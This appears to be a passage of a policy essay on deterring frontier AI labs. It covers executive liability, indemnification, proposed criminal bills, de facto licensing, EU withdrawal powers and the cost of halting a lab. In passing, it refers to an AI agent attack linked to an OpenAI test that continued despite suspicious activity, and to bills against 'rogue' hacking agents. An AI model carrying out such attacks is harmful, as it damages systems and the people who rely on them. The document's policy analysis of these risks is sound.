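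Large companies often avoid conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors file charges but put them on hold, usually for about three years, and drop them if the company pays a penalty, cooperates and improves its controls. American prosecutors came to rely on these agreements partly because, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, they feared destroying another company.

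Such deals do not keep every company out of trouble. In a speech in October 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. That figure does not measure how many companies reoffend after settling. A bank with 200,000 employees also has many more chances to break the law than a small firm, and a company's second case may involve a different country and different managers.

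Boeing is a closer comparison for an AI lab because its case was about safety. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived regulators about the plane's flight-control software. It agreed to improve its compliance program and to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. In January 2024, two days before the agreement expired, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight.

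The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The department then made a new deal without a conviction, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025. The government depends on Boeing for military aircraft and much of American civil aviation. If officials come to see a frontier lab as equally hard to replace, its executives may not find the threat of a conviction very credible.

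In the Boeing case, prosecutors also charged only one individual, the pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Garrett found in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) that prosecutors had charged individuals in about a third of 306 cases that companies settled between 2001 and 2014 through deferred prosecution or similar agreements.

### Why an executive might be easier to deter

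Personal penalties threaten the people who make the decisions, and their effect depends less on who owns the company than a fine's does. A prison sentence would affect Altman as much as anyone, whether or not he owns shares in OpenAI.

Becker noted that prison costs more to people who could earn more outside it, so the same sentence penalizes a rich executive more. The table uses invented values for what a conviction would cost four people who could help their lab gain $200 million by skipping a required test. The chance of conviction must exceed the figure in the last column to deter each person.

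| Person | Personal gain | Cost of a conviction | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with a bonus for launching on time | $2 million | $50 million | 4% |
| Anthropic founder with 1.4% of the company | $2.8 million | $1 billion | 0.3% |
| Chief executive with no shares | Nothing | $50 million | Any |
| Chief executive who would give up $100 million to keep the lab ahead | $100 million | $50 million | Impossible |

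These percentages are much lower than the chances needed to deter a whole company with the fines available under American AI laws. The last row is the exception, because someone who sincerely believes that the world will be worse off if a rival wins might accept prison, just as they might accept a fine. Prison or a ban from the industry would then work mainly by stopping that leader from running the lab, rather than by deterrence.

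However, the chance of conviction may be very low. Prosecutors normally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what an executive knew, and in a large organization bad news often doesn't reach executives. Lawmakers have tried to address this by punishing executives for violations they should have prevented, requiring executives to sign statements, and giving each one a defined area of responsibility.

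### Executives who should have prevented it

Under the responsible-officer doctrine, an American executive can be guilty of a crime without taking part in it or knowing about it. The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, the general manager of a small company that shipped mislabeled and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree whether the company was guilty but convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1943.

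*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this reasoning to a much larger organization. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. After the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rats in a Baltimore warehouse, he passed the problem to subordinates. Inspectors returned and found more signs of rats. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defense.

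Park's fine was $250. Penalties for crimes that require no guilty mind can now be more serious, but they are still modest. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of Quality Egg, Jack and Peter DeCoster, after the company's eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak. Slabe explains that the Supreme Court has largely limited strict criminal liability to offenses with light penalties. A legislature therefore must choose between an offense that is easy to prove and one that carries a long sentence.

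Courts have applied the doctrine mostly to laws on food, drugs and the environment. No comparable federal law makes the release of an unsafe AI model a crime, and SB 53 has only civil penalties. If Congress created such an offense, the Park standard would suit the events before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI let a test continue despite suspicious activity. A prosecutor would need to show that an executive had the authority to stop the test and failed to use it, but not that the executive had read the warnings.

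#### Signing for the truth

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is willful.

A signature makes it harder to claim ignorance later, and many executives protect themselves by requiring subordinates to sign similar statements. But a signature doesn't guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under this provision, was acquitted in 2005 even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud.

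Anthropic's executives must now certify its financial reports because it is a listed company, but the certification covers safety only where safety affects what the company tells investors. A legislature could require a similar signature on a frontier AI framework or a report about a model's risks. The requirement would work best for facts, such as whether the lab ran a particular test or knew of an incident. An executive who had signed a general statement of compliance could still point to ambiguous wording, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

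#### A named manager for each risk

Britain began its Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016. Regulators must approve the people who hold certain senior positions, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps but dropped the idea before the regime started, so regulators must prove that the manager didn't take them. Under a separate offense, a manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can be sentenced to up to seven years in prison.

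In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that a supplier was ready for the move. His case resembles an AI lab launching a model on a schedule that its safety tests cannot support. It shows that a regulator can identify the person responsible for a technical failure, but the process took five years and a senior bank executive could afford the fine.

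### Evidence that personal liability works

In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had identified as responsible for misstated accounts in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs. Prosecutors charged 28%, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

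These numbers cover only people whom the authorities caught and named, all of whom had gone ahead despite the risk. They show that the penalty is large, but they are weak evidence of how many others it deterred. Managers were also more likely to lose their jobs at better-governed companies. Anthropic's leaders may be less likely to lose theirs than most managers in the study, because the trust would find it hard to dismiss the chief executive against the founders' wishes.

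Better evidence of deterrence comes from nineteenth-century bankers. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks in New England from 1867 to 1880. When a national bank failed, its shareholders, including its managers, could owe its creditors money beyond what they had invested. Under the old marriage laws, a husband's creditors could often take property that his wife had brought into the marriage. New laws protected that property, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers in similar jobs could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on when they had married.

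Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and keep renewing bad loans, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was stronger where the wife had brought more property into the marriage, as one would expect if the managers were responding to their own liability. Protecting the managers did not visibly increase investment in the surrounding counties.

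A study of the Great Depression suggests the same, although it concerns shareholders. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks in neighboring American states. Banks whose shareholders could lose only their investment had a 29% higher rate of distress than banks whose shareholders were liable for more.

Both studies show that people took less risk when more of their own money was at stake, something the reviews of corporate crime could not show clearly. But most of the banks were small, and an ordinary banker could lose much of his household's wealth if his bank failed. An executive who owns billions of dollars in shares would not feel the same liability as strongly. AI executives may also take risks because they believe they are protecting the world from a worse lab, a motive the bankers did not have.

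The evidence on Britain's regime is more recent and much weaker. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, surveyed firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and about 95% said that the regime was having a positive effect on individual behavior. Firms may be reluctant to criticize rules to the regulator that enforces them, and the survey had no comparison group. It does suggest that managers can tolerate having their responsibilities written down. The British government nevertheless announced in July 2025 that it wanted to halve the burden of the regime, which firms had criticized as slow and bureaucratic.

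### When the company pays for its executives

A personal fine doesn't deter an executive who expects the company to pay it. Delaware law generally allows a company to cover its directors' and officers' legal costs and liabilities, known as indemnification, if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to think their conduct was unlawful. Companies can pay for lawyers as the case goes on and buy insurance for some liabilities they cannot cover themselves.

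Outside directors, meaning those who are not employees, almost never pay out of their own pockets when they are sued. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Black, Cheffins and Klausner, found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies paid damages or legal costs themselves. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a shareholder lawsuit that accused them of neglecting safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and insurers paid the whole $237.5 million.

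A legislature can forbid companies from paying their managers' fines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority prohibits firms from paying the fines it imposes on their employees and directors, and nobody may insure against those fines. A company can still reimburse a manager by raising their salary later, which is difficult to detect, but it can't take on a prison sentence or an industry ban for them.

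A ban on indemnification would make little difference to the richest founders, because a $10 million fine is trivial to someone with shares worth billions. A ban from senior positions would be more serious because it would take away their work, but a founder can influence a company without holding a job there. At Anthropic, an effective ban would also have to cover a founder's say over the Class F share. Lawsuits can also threaten leaders' positions. Musk's case against OpenAI, for example, sought to remove its leaders.

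### Should liability follow power or decisions?

Directors and trustees with no financial stake are the easiest people to deter, so they are also the easiest to make too cautious. Suppose a part-time director thinks that approving a useful model carries a 1% chance of a $5 million personal penalty, an expected cost of $50,000. The director gets no share of the profits if the launch goes well, so blocking the model is the safer choice, even if releasing it would have done far more good than harm.

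The director might also resign. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) found that an increase in personal liability in India made people less willing to serve, especially at companies with greater legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic need outside directors who understand AI, and most of them have other offers.

Liability would not make these outsiders better informed. Weiss distinguishes unsafe decisions caused by conflicting interests from those caused by failing to recognize a danger. The threat of punishment can help prevent the first kind. But if OpenAI's safety committee approves a dangerous model because nobody told its part-time members about a failed test, punishing those members would do little to prevent similar mistakes, except perhaps by making them ask more questions.

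The responsible-officer doctrine would affect OpenAI and Anthropic differently. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, so its members would have the kind of authority that led to Park's conviction. Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management and could more easily say they were powerless. Basing liability on formal power would therefore leave stronger overseers more exposed, and OpenAI's Foundation might respond by asking for weaker powers.

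Liability for day-to-day decisions avoids this problem and threatens people who are closer to the information. At OpenAI, it would fall first on Altman or whomever he designates to approve releases. It could also cover the executives responsible for containing models during tests and responding to incidents. At Anthropic, versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy published through 2025 gave the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether safeguards were adequate. Each lab could name these people in advance, as British banks do.

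A lab that had to name a responsible person might choose somebody expendable. When Braithwaite interviewed pharmaceutical executives for *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984), some told him about companies with a "vice-president responsible for going to jail", who took the legal risk in exchange for a later promotion. Regulators could reduce this danger by checking whether the named person has the power to delay a launch. They could also make the chief executive responsible for any decision that overrules that person.

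The best arrangement is probably to put the main liability on full-time executives and give the overseers a few narrow duties. A director on OpenAI's safety committee, for example, could face a penalty for ignoring a written warning or hiding one from a regulator, but not for an honest misjudgment about whether a model was safe. Deterrence would then depend mainly on the threat against executives, which the historical evidence supports better than the threat against overseers.

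### Bills that threaten prison

Several politicians have proposed criminal penalties since 2025, mostly for companies. Tsetis (2026) argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that executives should face personal legal consequences when they knowingly put the public at risk.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy, is the proposal closest to the Hugging Face case. It would amend the federal hacking law. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. A person or company operating an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause such damage. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute.

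OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, since it was testing that ability. The main question at trial would be whether its safeguards were reasonable, much as under Slabe's proposal, but the prosecution would presumably have to prove that they were not. Murphy said that executives might go to prison if their products cause damage. But the tests 葉 describes apply to developers and operators in general, and a prosecutor might still struggle to show which executive was personally at fault.

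At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, law professor Paul Ohm said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of existing hacking laws (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

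Reports differed in early October on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they were planning to. Several Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China, so the bill may not advance.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose much harsher penalties for a different kind of conduct. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would impose up to 20 years in prison on anyone who violates a ban on superintelligent AI or a temporary pause on advanced development. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They had not released the full text when they announced the plan in September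 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described support for it as unclear.

A 20-year sentence could deter even a very rich founder, even if the chance of conviction were low. But the summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches, or could easily be modified to match, human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Developers could argue for years about whether a model meets that definition. A jury might also hesitate to convict someone who would face 20 years in prison over a disputed benchmark, which is the problem Becker saw with very severe penalties.

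Other proposals are narrower. The GUARD Act would make companies criminally liable if their chatbots solicit sexual content from minors or produce it for them (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). A Senate committee sent an amended version to the full chamber in May 2026 (U.S. Senate, *S. 3062*, 2025). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes criminal fines for chatbots that solicit minors for sexual conduct or encourage self-harm. The maximum is $100,000 per offense, which Anthropic took in every 47 seconds in the third quarter of 2026.

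FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) reports that Florida Attorney General Uthmeier has proposed criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products help people commit crimes. Such penalties would affect an AI lab far more often than the Hawley-Murphy bill, because people use chatbots for so many things, including crime. Unless the law excused companies that took reasonable precautions, a lab could reduce its risk only by making its models less useful or keeping them out of Florida.

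## Would suspending a lab's business work, and would the threat be believed?

Governments can also make a lab stop selling a model, training one or taking on customers. Fear of a halt might keep a lab from breaking the rules. Even if it doesn't, a halt can prevent harm by taking away the lab's ability to cause it, which is called incapacitation.

The most direct way to threaten to suspend a lab's business is to license developers and withdraw the license of any that break the rules. No jurisdiction has a law that licenses frontier developers. China makes companies register generative AI services before offering them to the public, but this requirement covers products, not model development. The closest equivalents elsewhere are an EU order to take a model off the market, a court injunction and, since June 2026, an American practice that closely resembles licensing.

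### Licensing without a law

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for sharing frontier models with the government. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, wherever they lived, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied, though CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not demand a general shutdown.

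Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in early July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the system as involuntary preapproval. OpenAI's motive is an inference, since the company said only that the government had asked. If the inference is right, the threat of a halt changed OpenAI's release plans within days.

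The legal basis for suspending a lab's business is shaky. Just Security argued that a mandatory permit system not authorized by statute would be "immediately frustrated by the courts". Export controls do rest on a statute, but LawAI objects that the government is using legally questionable powers designed for other purposes and giving the affected company no due process. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finished its framework in August but had not published it by mid-October.

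Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because a lab has little reason to obey a rule if obeying doesn't protect it from a halt. Suppose a halt would cost a lab $30 billion, and skipping a required test would gain it $200 million. If skipping the test raises the chance of a halt from zero to 1%, the expected cost is $300 million and the lab is better off running the test. But if the lab thinks it already faces a 5% chance of a halt for political reasons, and skipping the test raises that only to 5.5%, the extra expected cost is $150 million and the lab is better off skipping the test.

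Labs have some reason to think this way. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to exclude it as a supplier. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. But it wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps to keep the right to overrule the president. Those safeguards would also make the threat of suspension depend more on a lab's conduct.

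### How the EU would take a model off the market

The EU's powers are public and have a clear legal basis. The European Commission's AI Office would reach an order in three stages, which Lawfare sets out:

1. It requests documents, such as technical descriptions and reports on a model's risks.
2. If these are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including source code.
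3. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to comply, to reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The European Commission prefers informal compliance talks, which would normally come first. The office can also hold a formal dialogue with the company before the second and third stages. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case.

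A slow procedure is a serious weakness when labs replace their best models every few months. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and did not fine it until December 2025. If a withdrawal order took two years, the developer would probably have retired the model already. The AI Office is also short of staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

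The order would apply only to the EU market, so it could not stop a lab from training a model in Texas or using it for research in San Francisco. If the lab ignored the order, the Commission's main recourse would be a fine, capped at the same 3% as for other violations. If a lab makes much more than the maximum fine in Europe, the strength of the withdrawal threat depends on the Commission's ability to enforce the order.

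Courts can act faster, since American judges can issue temporary orders within days, and someone who disobeys risks daily fines or jail for contempt. California's complaint against OpenAI asks for an injunction, and Rohrer reported that Florida's attorney general is trying to stop development at OpenAI through the courts. But a judge considering an early injunction usually weighs the harm it would prevent against the harm it would cause, with little time to study the technology. A narrow order, such as one to keep a model off the internet during tests, is easier to justify than one closing a service with hundreds of millions of users.

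### From licenses to waiting periods

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he supported creating an agency to license the most capable AI projects and revoke the licenses of developers that failed to meet safety standards. That September, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Congress did not act on either idea, and by May 2025 Altman was warning senators against requiring government approval before a model's release.

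The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that threatens 20-year prison terms has since revived the idea in a much stricter form. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for "advanced" AI work, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The department could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology improved. Some violators could also face a ten-year ban from the industry.

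In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law that falls between a license and a fine. It has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and capability thresholds that a lab could pass only with matching improvements in safety. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

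Two of the proposed powers could stop a lab's work. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Every frontier lab would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. The wait would not be a punishment, but the government could use the blocking power as one against labs that had hidden risks or skipped tests.

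White House adviser David Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026), and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The charge of capture is weaker because the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small competitors. But the leading labs would know far more than the regulator about what counts as a dangerous capability, and could use that knowledge to shape the rules.

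Definitions are a more practical problem. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A waiting period avoids part of this problem by restricting a particular model for a fixed time, but regulators would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which uses count as research on capabilities.

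Other critics think the plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He supports the blocking power but expects disputes over judgment calls, because nobody yet knows how to assess these risks reliably. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in other labs copying them.

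In an earlier essay, Amodei compared evaluators inside labs to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The government's power to block models answers part of this objection, as long as labs believe the government would use it.

### What would a 90-day halt cost?

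A lab can replace money more easily than time. Anthropic has ample cash and credit, but neither could restore three months of lost research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing time would matter to leaders who want to win the race for the sake of the mission, even if they own no shares.

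The next table estimates what Anthropic would lose if a government stopped all its sales for 90 days. The sales figure comes from Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. The other inputs are invented: that it would save running costs equal to 40% of lost sales, that a tenth of its customers would stay away for another year, and that the halt would add a 40% chance of losing a technical lead worth $50 billion.

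| Effect on Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales lost over 90 days | $16.6 billion |
| Running costs saved | −$6.6 billion |
| Loss from customers who stay away for a year, after costs | $4.1 billion |
| Expected loss from falling behind rivals | $20 billion |
| **Total cost of the halt** | **$34.1 billion** |
| Largest possible EU fine, based on estimated 2026 revenue | $1.5 billion |

The lost sales alone are about 11 times the largest fine, and the halt's total cost is about 23 times that fine. Deterring a violation worth $200 million would require a 13% chance of the fine but only a 0.6% chance of the halt. If the technical lead turned out to be worth nothing, the halt would still cost $14.1 billion, and the required chance of a halt would be 1.4%.

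The halt therefore doesn't have to be very credible to deter labs more than the fine does. If labs thought a regulator who caught them would certainly impose the $1.5 billion fine, but would order the halt only one time in 20, the halt would still deter slightly more, because its expected cost would be $1.7 billion.

A lab that cares only about its place in the race is harder to deter. If skipping a test lets it release a model a month early, and getting caught stops it for three months, skipping the test saves time on average if the chance of a halt is below one in three. A six-month halt would lower that threshold to one in six. To deter such a lab, regulators need longer halts or much better detection than the dollar figures imply.

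EU fines could be largest for Alphabet, but a halt on AI sales would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more, because they would lose nearly all their income. Alphabet could keep selling advertisements and SpaceX could keep launching satellites, so these two parent companies could pay their AI researchers for years without any income from AI.

#### Some delays cost very little

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for delaying its own training. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the rise.

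This is weak evidence that an imposed halt would cost a lab little. Anthropic chose the timing, kept selling its existing models and could end the delay when it liked. The shares had also fallen below their offer price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. Investors would take a forced halt as a sign that the company had done something wrong and might do it again.

The delay may also have slowed Anthropic's progress very little. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. By contrast, the group estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company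 kept it up. These estimates rest on very uncertain inputs, but the comparison makes sense because a lab can do other useful work while a training run is delayed.

### Three companies that authorities restrained

Whether anyone would believe the threat of a long halt depends on what authorities have done before. No government has shut down a frontier lab for breaking safety rules, so the evidence has to come from past cases involving an accounting firm, a bank and an aircraft maker.

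#### Arthur Andersen, 2002

In March 2002, the Justice Department announced charges against Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, for destroying documents about its client Enron. A jury convicted the firm in June. The securities regulator's rules barred convicted firms from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. The firm lost its business even though the court fined it only $500,000.

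Andersen asked Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to lead an overhaul, but clients left before the firm could reform, and the plan collapsed. Most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had nothing to do with Enron and had to find other work. Its clients needed new auditors at short notice. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions were wrong, but this was too late to save the firm.

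The case showed that the government could destroy a major company, but it also made the threat less believable. In August 2005 prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG, one of the four remaining large accounting firms, for selling illegal tax shelters. But they accepted $456 million and a deferred prosecution agreement, partly because losing another big auditor would have left public companies with only three. A regulator deciding whether to close one of a handful of frontier labs would face a similar problem.

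Andersen's collapse was unusual. Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), looked for public companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. Prosecutors may have chosen companies that could survive a conviction, but his result still suggests that authorities can punish most companies severely without destroying them.

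#### Wells Fargo, 2018 to 2025

The Federal Reserve used a more limited restriction against Wells Fargo, whose employees had tried to meet sales targets by opening millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank could keep serving existing customers.

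The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's assets lasted more than seven years, far longer than the bank had expected. Wells Fargo replaced most of its board and hired a chief executive from outside the bank in 2019. By its own account, it eventually had about 10,000 more people working on risk and control. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025. JPMorgan Chase's assets had grown by about 70% over the same period, which gives some idea of the growth Wells Fargo missed.

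The limit also hurt customers. In April 2020 Wells Fargo said it restricted how much the bank could lend to small businesses under the government's pandemic relief program. The Federal Reserve exempted those loans within days. It made an exception when other people needed the bank, but kept the rest of the limit for another five years.

The long duration also shows how slowly the bank reformed. In December 2022 another regulator ordered it to pay $3.7 billion for mismanaging loans and accounts, though much of that misconduct dated from before the limit. The bank also faced lawsuits, fines and hearings in Congress, so nobody can say how much of the change the limit alone caused.

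#### Boeing from 2024

After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded similar planes for almost three weeks and capped Boeing's production at 38 MAX planes a month. Boeing replaced the head of the 737 program in February and its chief executive in August. It also gave the FAA a plan to train workers better and pass less unfinished work down the production line.

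The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025 after reviewing Boeing's progress. By then, airlines had received fewer planes than they had ordered, and suppliers had sold fewer parts. Southwest, for example, expected only 20 new MAX planes in 2024 instead of 46, and stopped flying to four airports. But the limit caused only some of this, because quality problems and a strike kept Boeing's output well below 38 a month for much of 2024.

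The Federal Reserve and the FAA could keep their restrictions in place because existing customers still had a bank and airlines could still fly most of their planes. Each regulator told the company what to fix and could loosen the restriction in steps. The Andersen conviction allowed neither continued service nor a gradual loosening. For a frontier lab, a limited halt with clear conditions for lifting it is therefore a more credible threat than closure, although these cases can't show whether it would deter other companies.

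### What might make authorities hesitate?

#### Customers and the military

Many businesses now build their products and daily work around one lab's models. A sudden shutdown would hurt them even though they had broken no rule, and they would complain loudly to politicians. They can usually switch to another lab, but perhaps not quickly, and the remaining labs may not have enough computing power for everyone. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that the harm to customers and their complaints do not always stop a government from acting, at least when it sees a threat to national security.

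Military use can protect a lab, as it seems to have protected Boeing. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems, and xAI's parent launches government satellites. An agency that wanted to halt either company might first have to persuade the Pentagon. Exempting military customers would reduce the Pentagon's resistance, but it would also leave a dangerous model running where a failure could be most serious.

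#### Foreign rivals

American officials may fear that a halt would help China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". Amodei puts the American labs' lead over China at no more than about six to twelve months in most cases. A 90-day halt on all the American labs could use up a quarter to half of that lead.

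Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal. This probably offsets only part of the loss, because Chinese labs also make progress independently.

The China argument is much weaker against suspending one lab. If Anthropic had to stop for 90 days, OpenAI and Google would continue, and the best American model would be at most slightly worse. The gains would go mainly to Anthropic's American competitors. Halting one lab would therefore punish it more harshly than pausing every lab, and with less risk to the country.

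#### Moving abroad

A lab might threaten to leave the market. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI could stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. The threat was never very strong, since OpenAI would lose the same sales by leaving Europe as it would under a European ban.

Moving out of the United States would be much harder. A lab would need to take thousands of employees with it and find enough electricity and advanced chips, whose export the American government controls. It would still need American customers. The most realistic danger is that a lab moves some training or testing to a country with weaker rules and keeps its headquarters in California. A law could cover this by applying to any company that sells in the United States, wherever it trains its models, but inspectors would need the foreign government's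 help.

### Which kind of halt?

These obstacles apply mostly to a complete ban, which the table compares with narrower halts. The judgments in the table are estimates based on the cases and calculations above, because governments have hardly used any of these measures against a frontier lab.

| What the lab must stop | Cost to the lab | Harm to others | Would labs believe the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
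| All sales and training | Enormous | High | Only after a disaster |
| Selling one model | High if it is the newest, otherwise low | Moderate | Yes, after June 2026 |
| One training run | Low if other research continues | Very low | Yes, if inspectors can check |
| Using a new model for research | High in a race | Very low | Yes, if inspectors can check |
| Taking on new customers | High for a growing lab | Low | Yes |

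A ban on new customers resembles the limit on Wells Fargo but would cost a frontier lab far more, because labs grow much faster than banks. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. If a regulator had frozen that revenue at the start of the year, Anthropic would have ended the year with less than a tenth of the quarterly sales it actually made, while existing customers kept the same service. The freeze would not make a dangerous model safer for those customers, so a regulator who feared immediate harm would also need to withdraw the model.

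Stopping a lab from using its newest model for research would make it lose time instead of money. Customers would notice nothing at first, so the government would face less pressure to give in. But the lab could break the order in secret, so inspectors would need access to its computing records and to staff who could tell them what the model was doing. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside labs could provide this information if they had to report to the government and could stay without the lab's permission.

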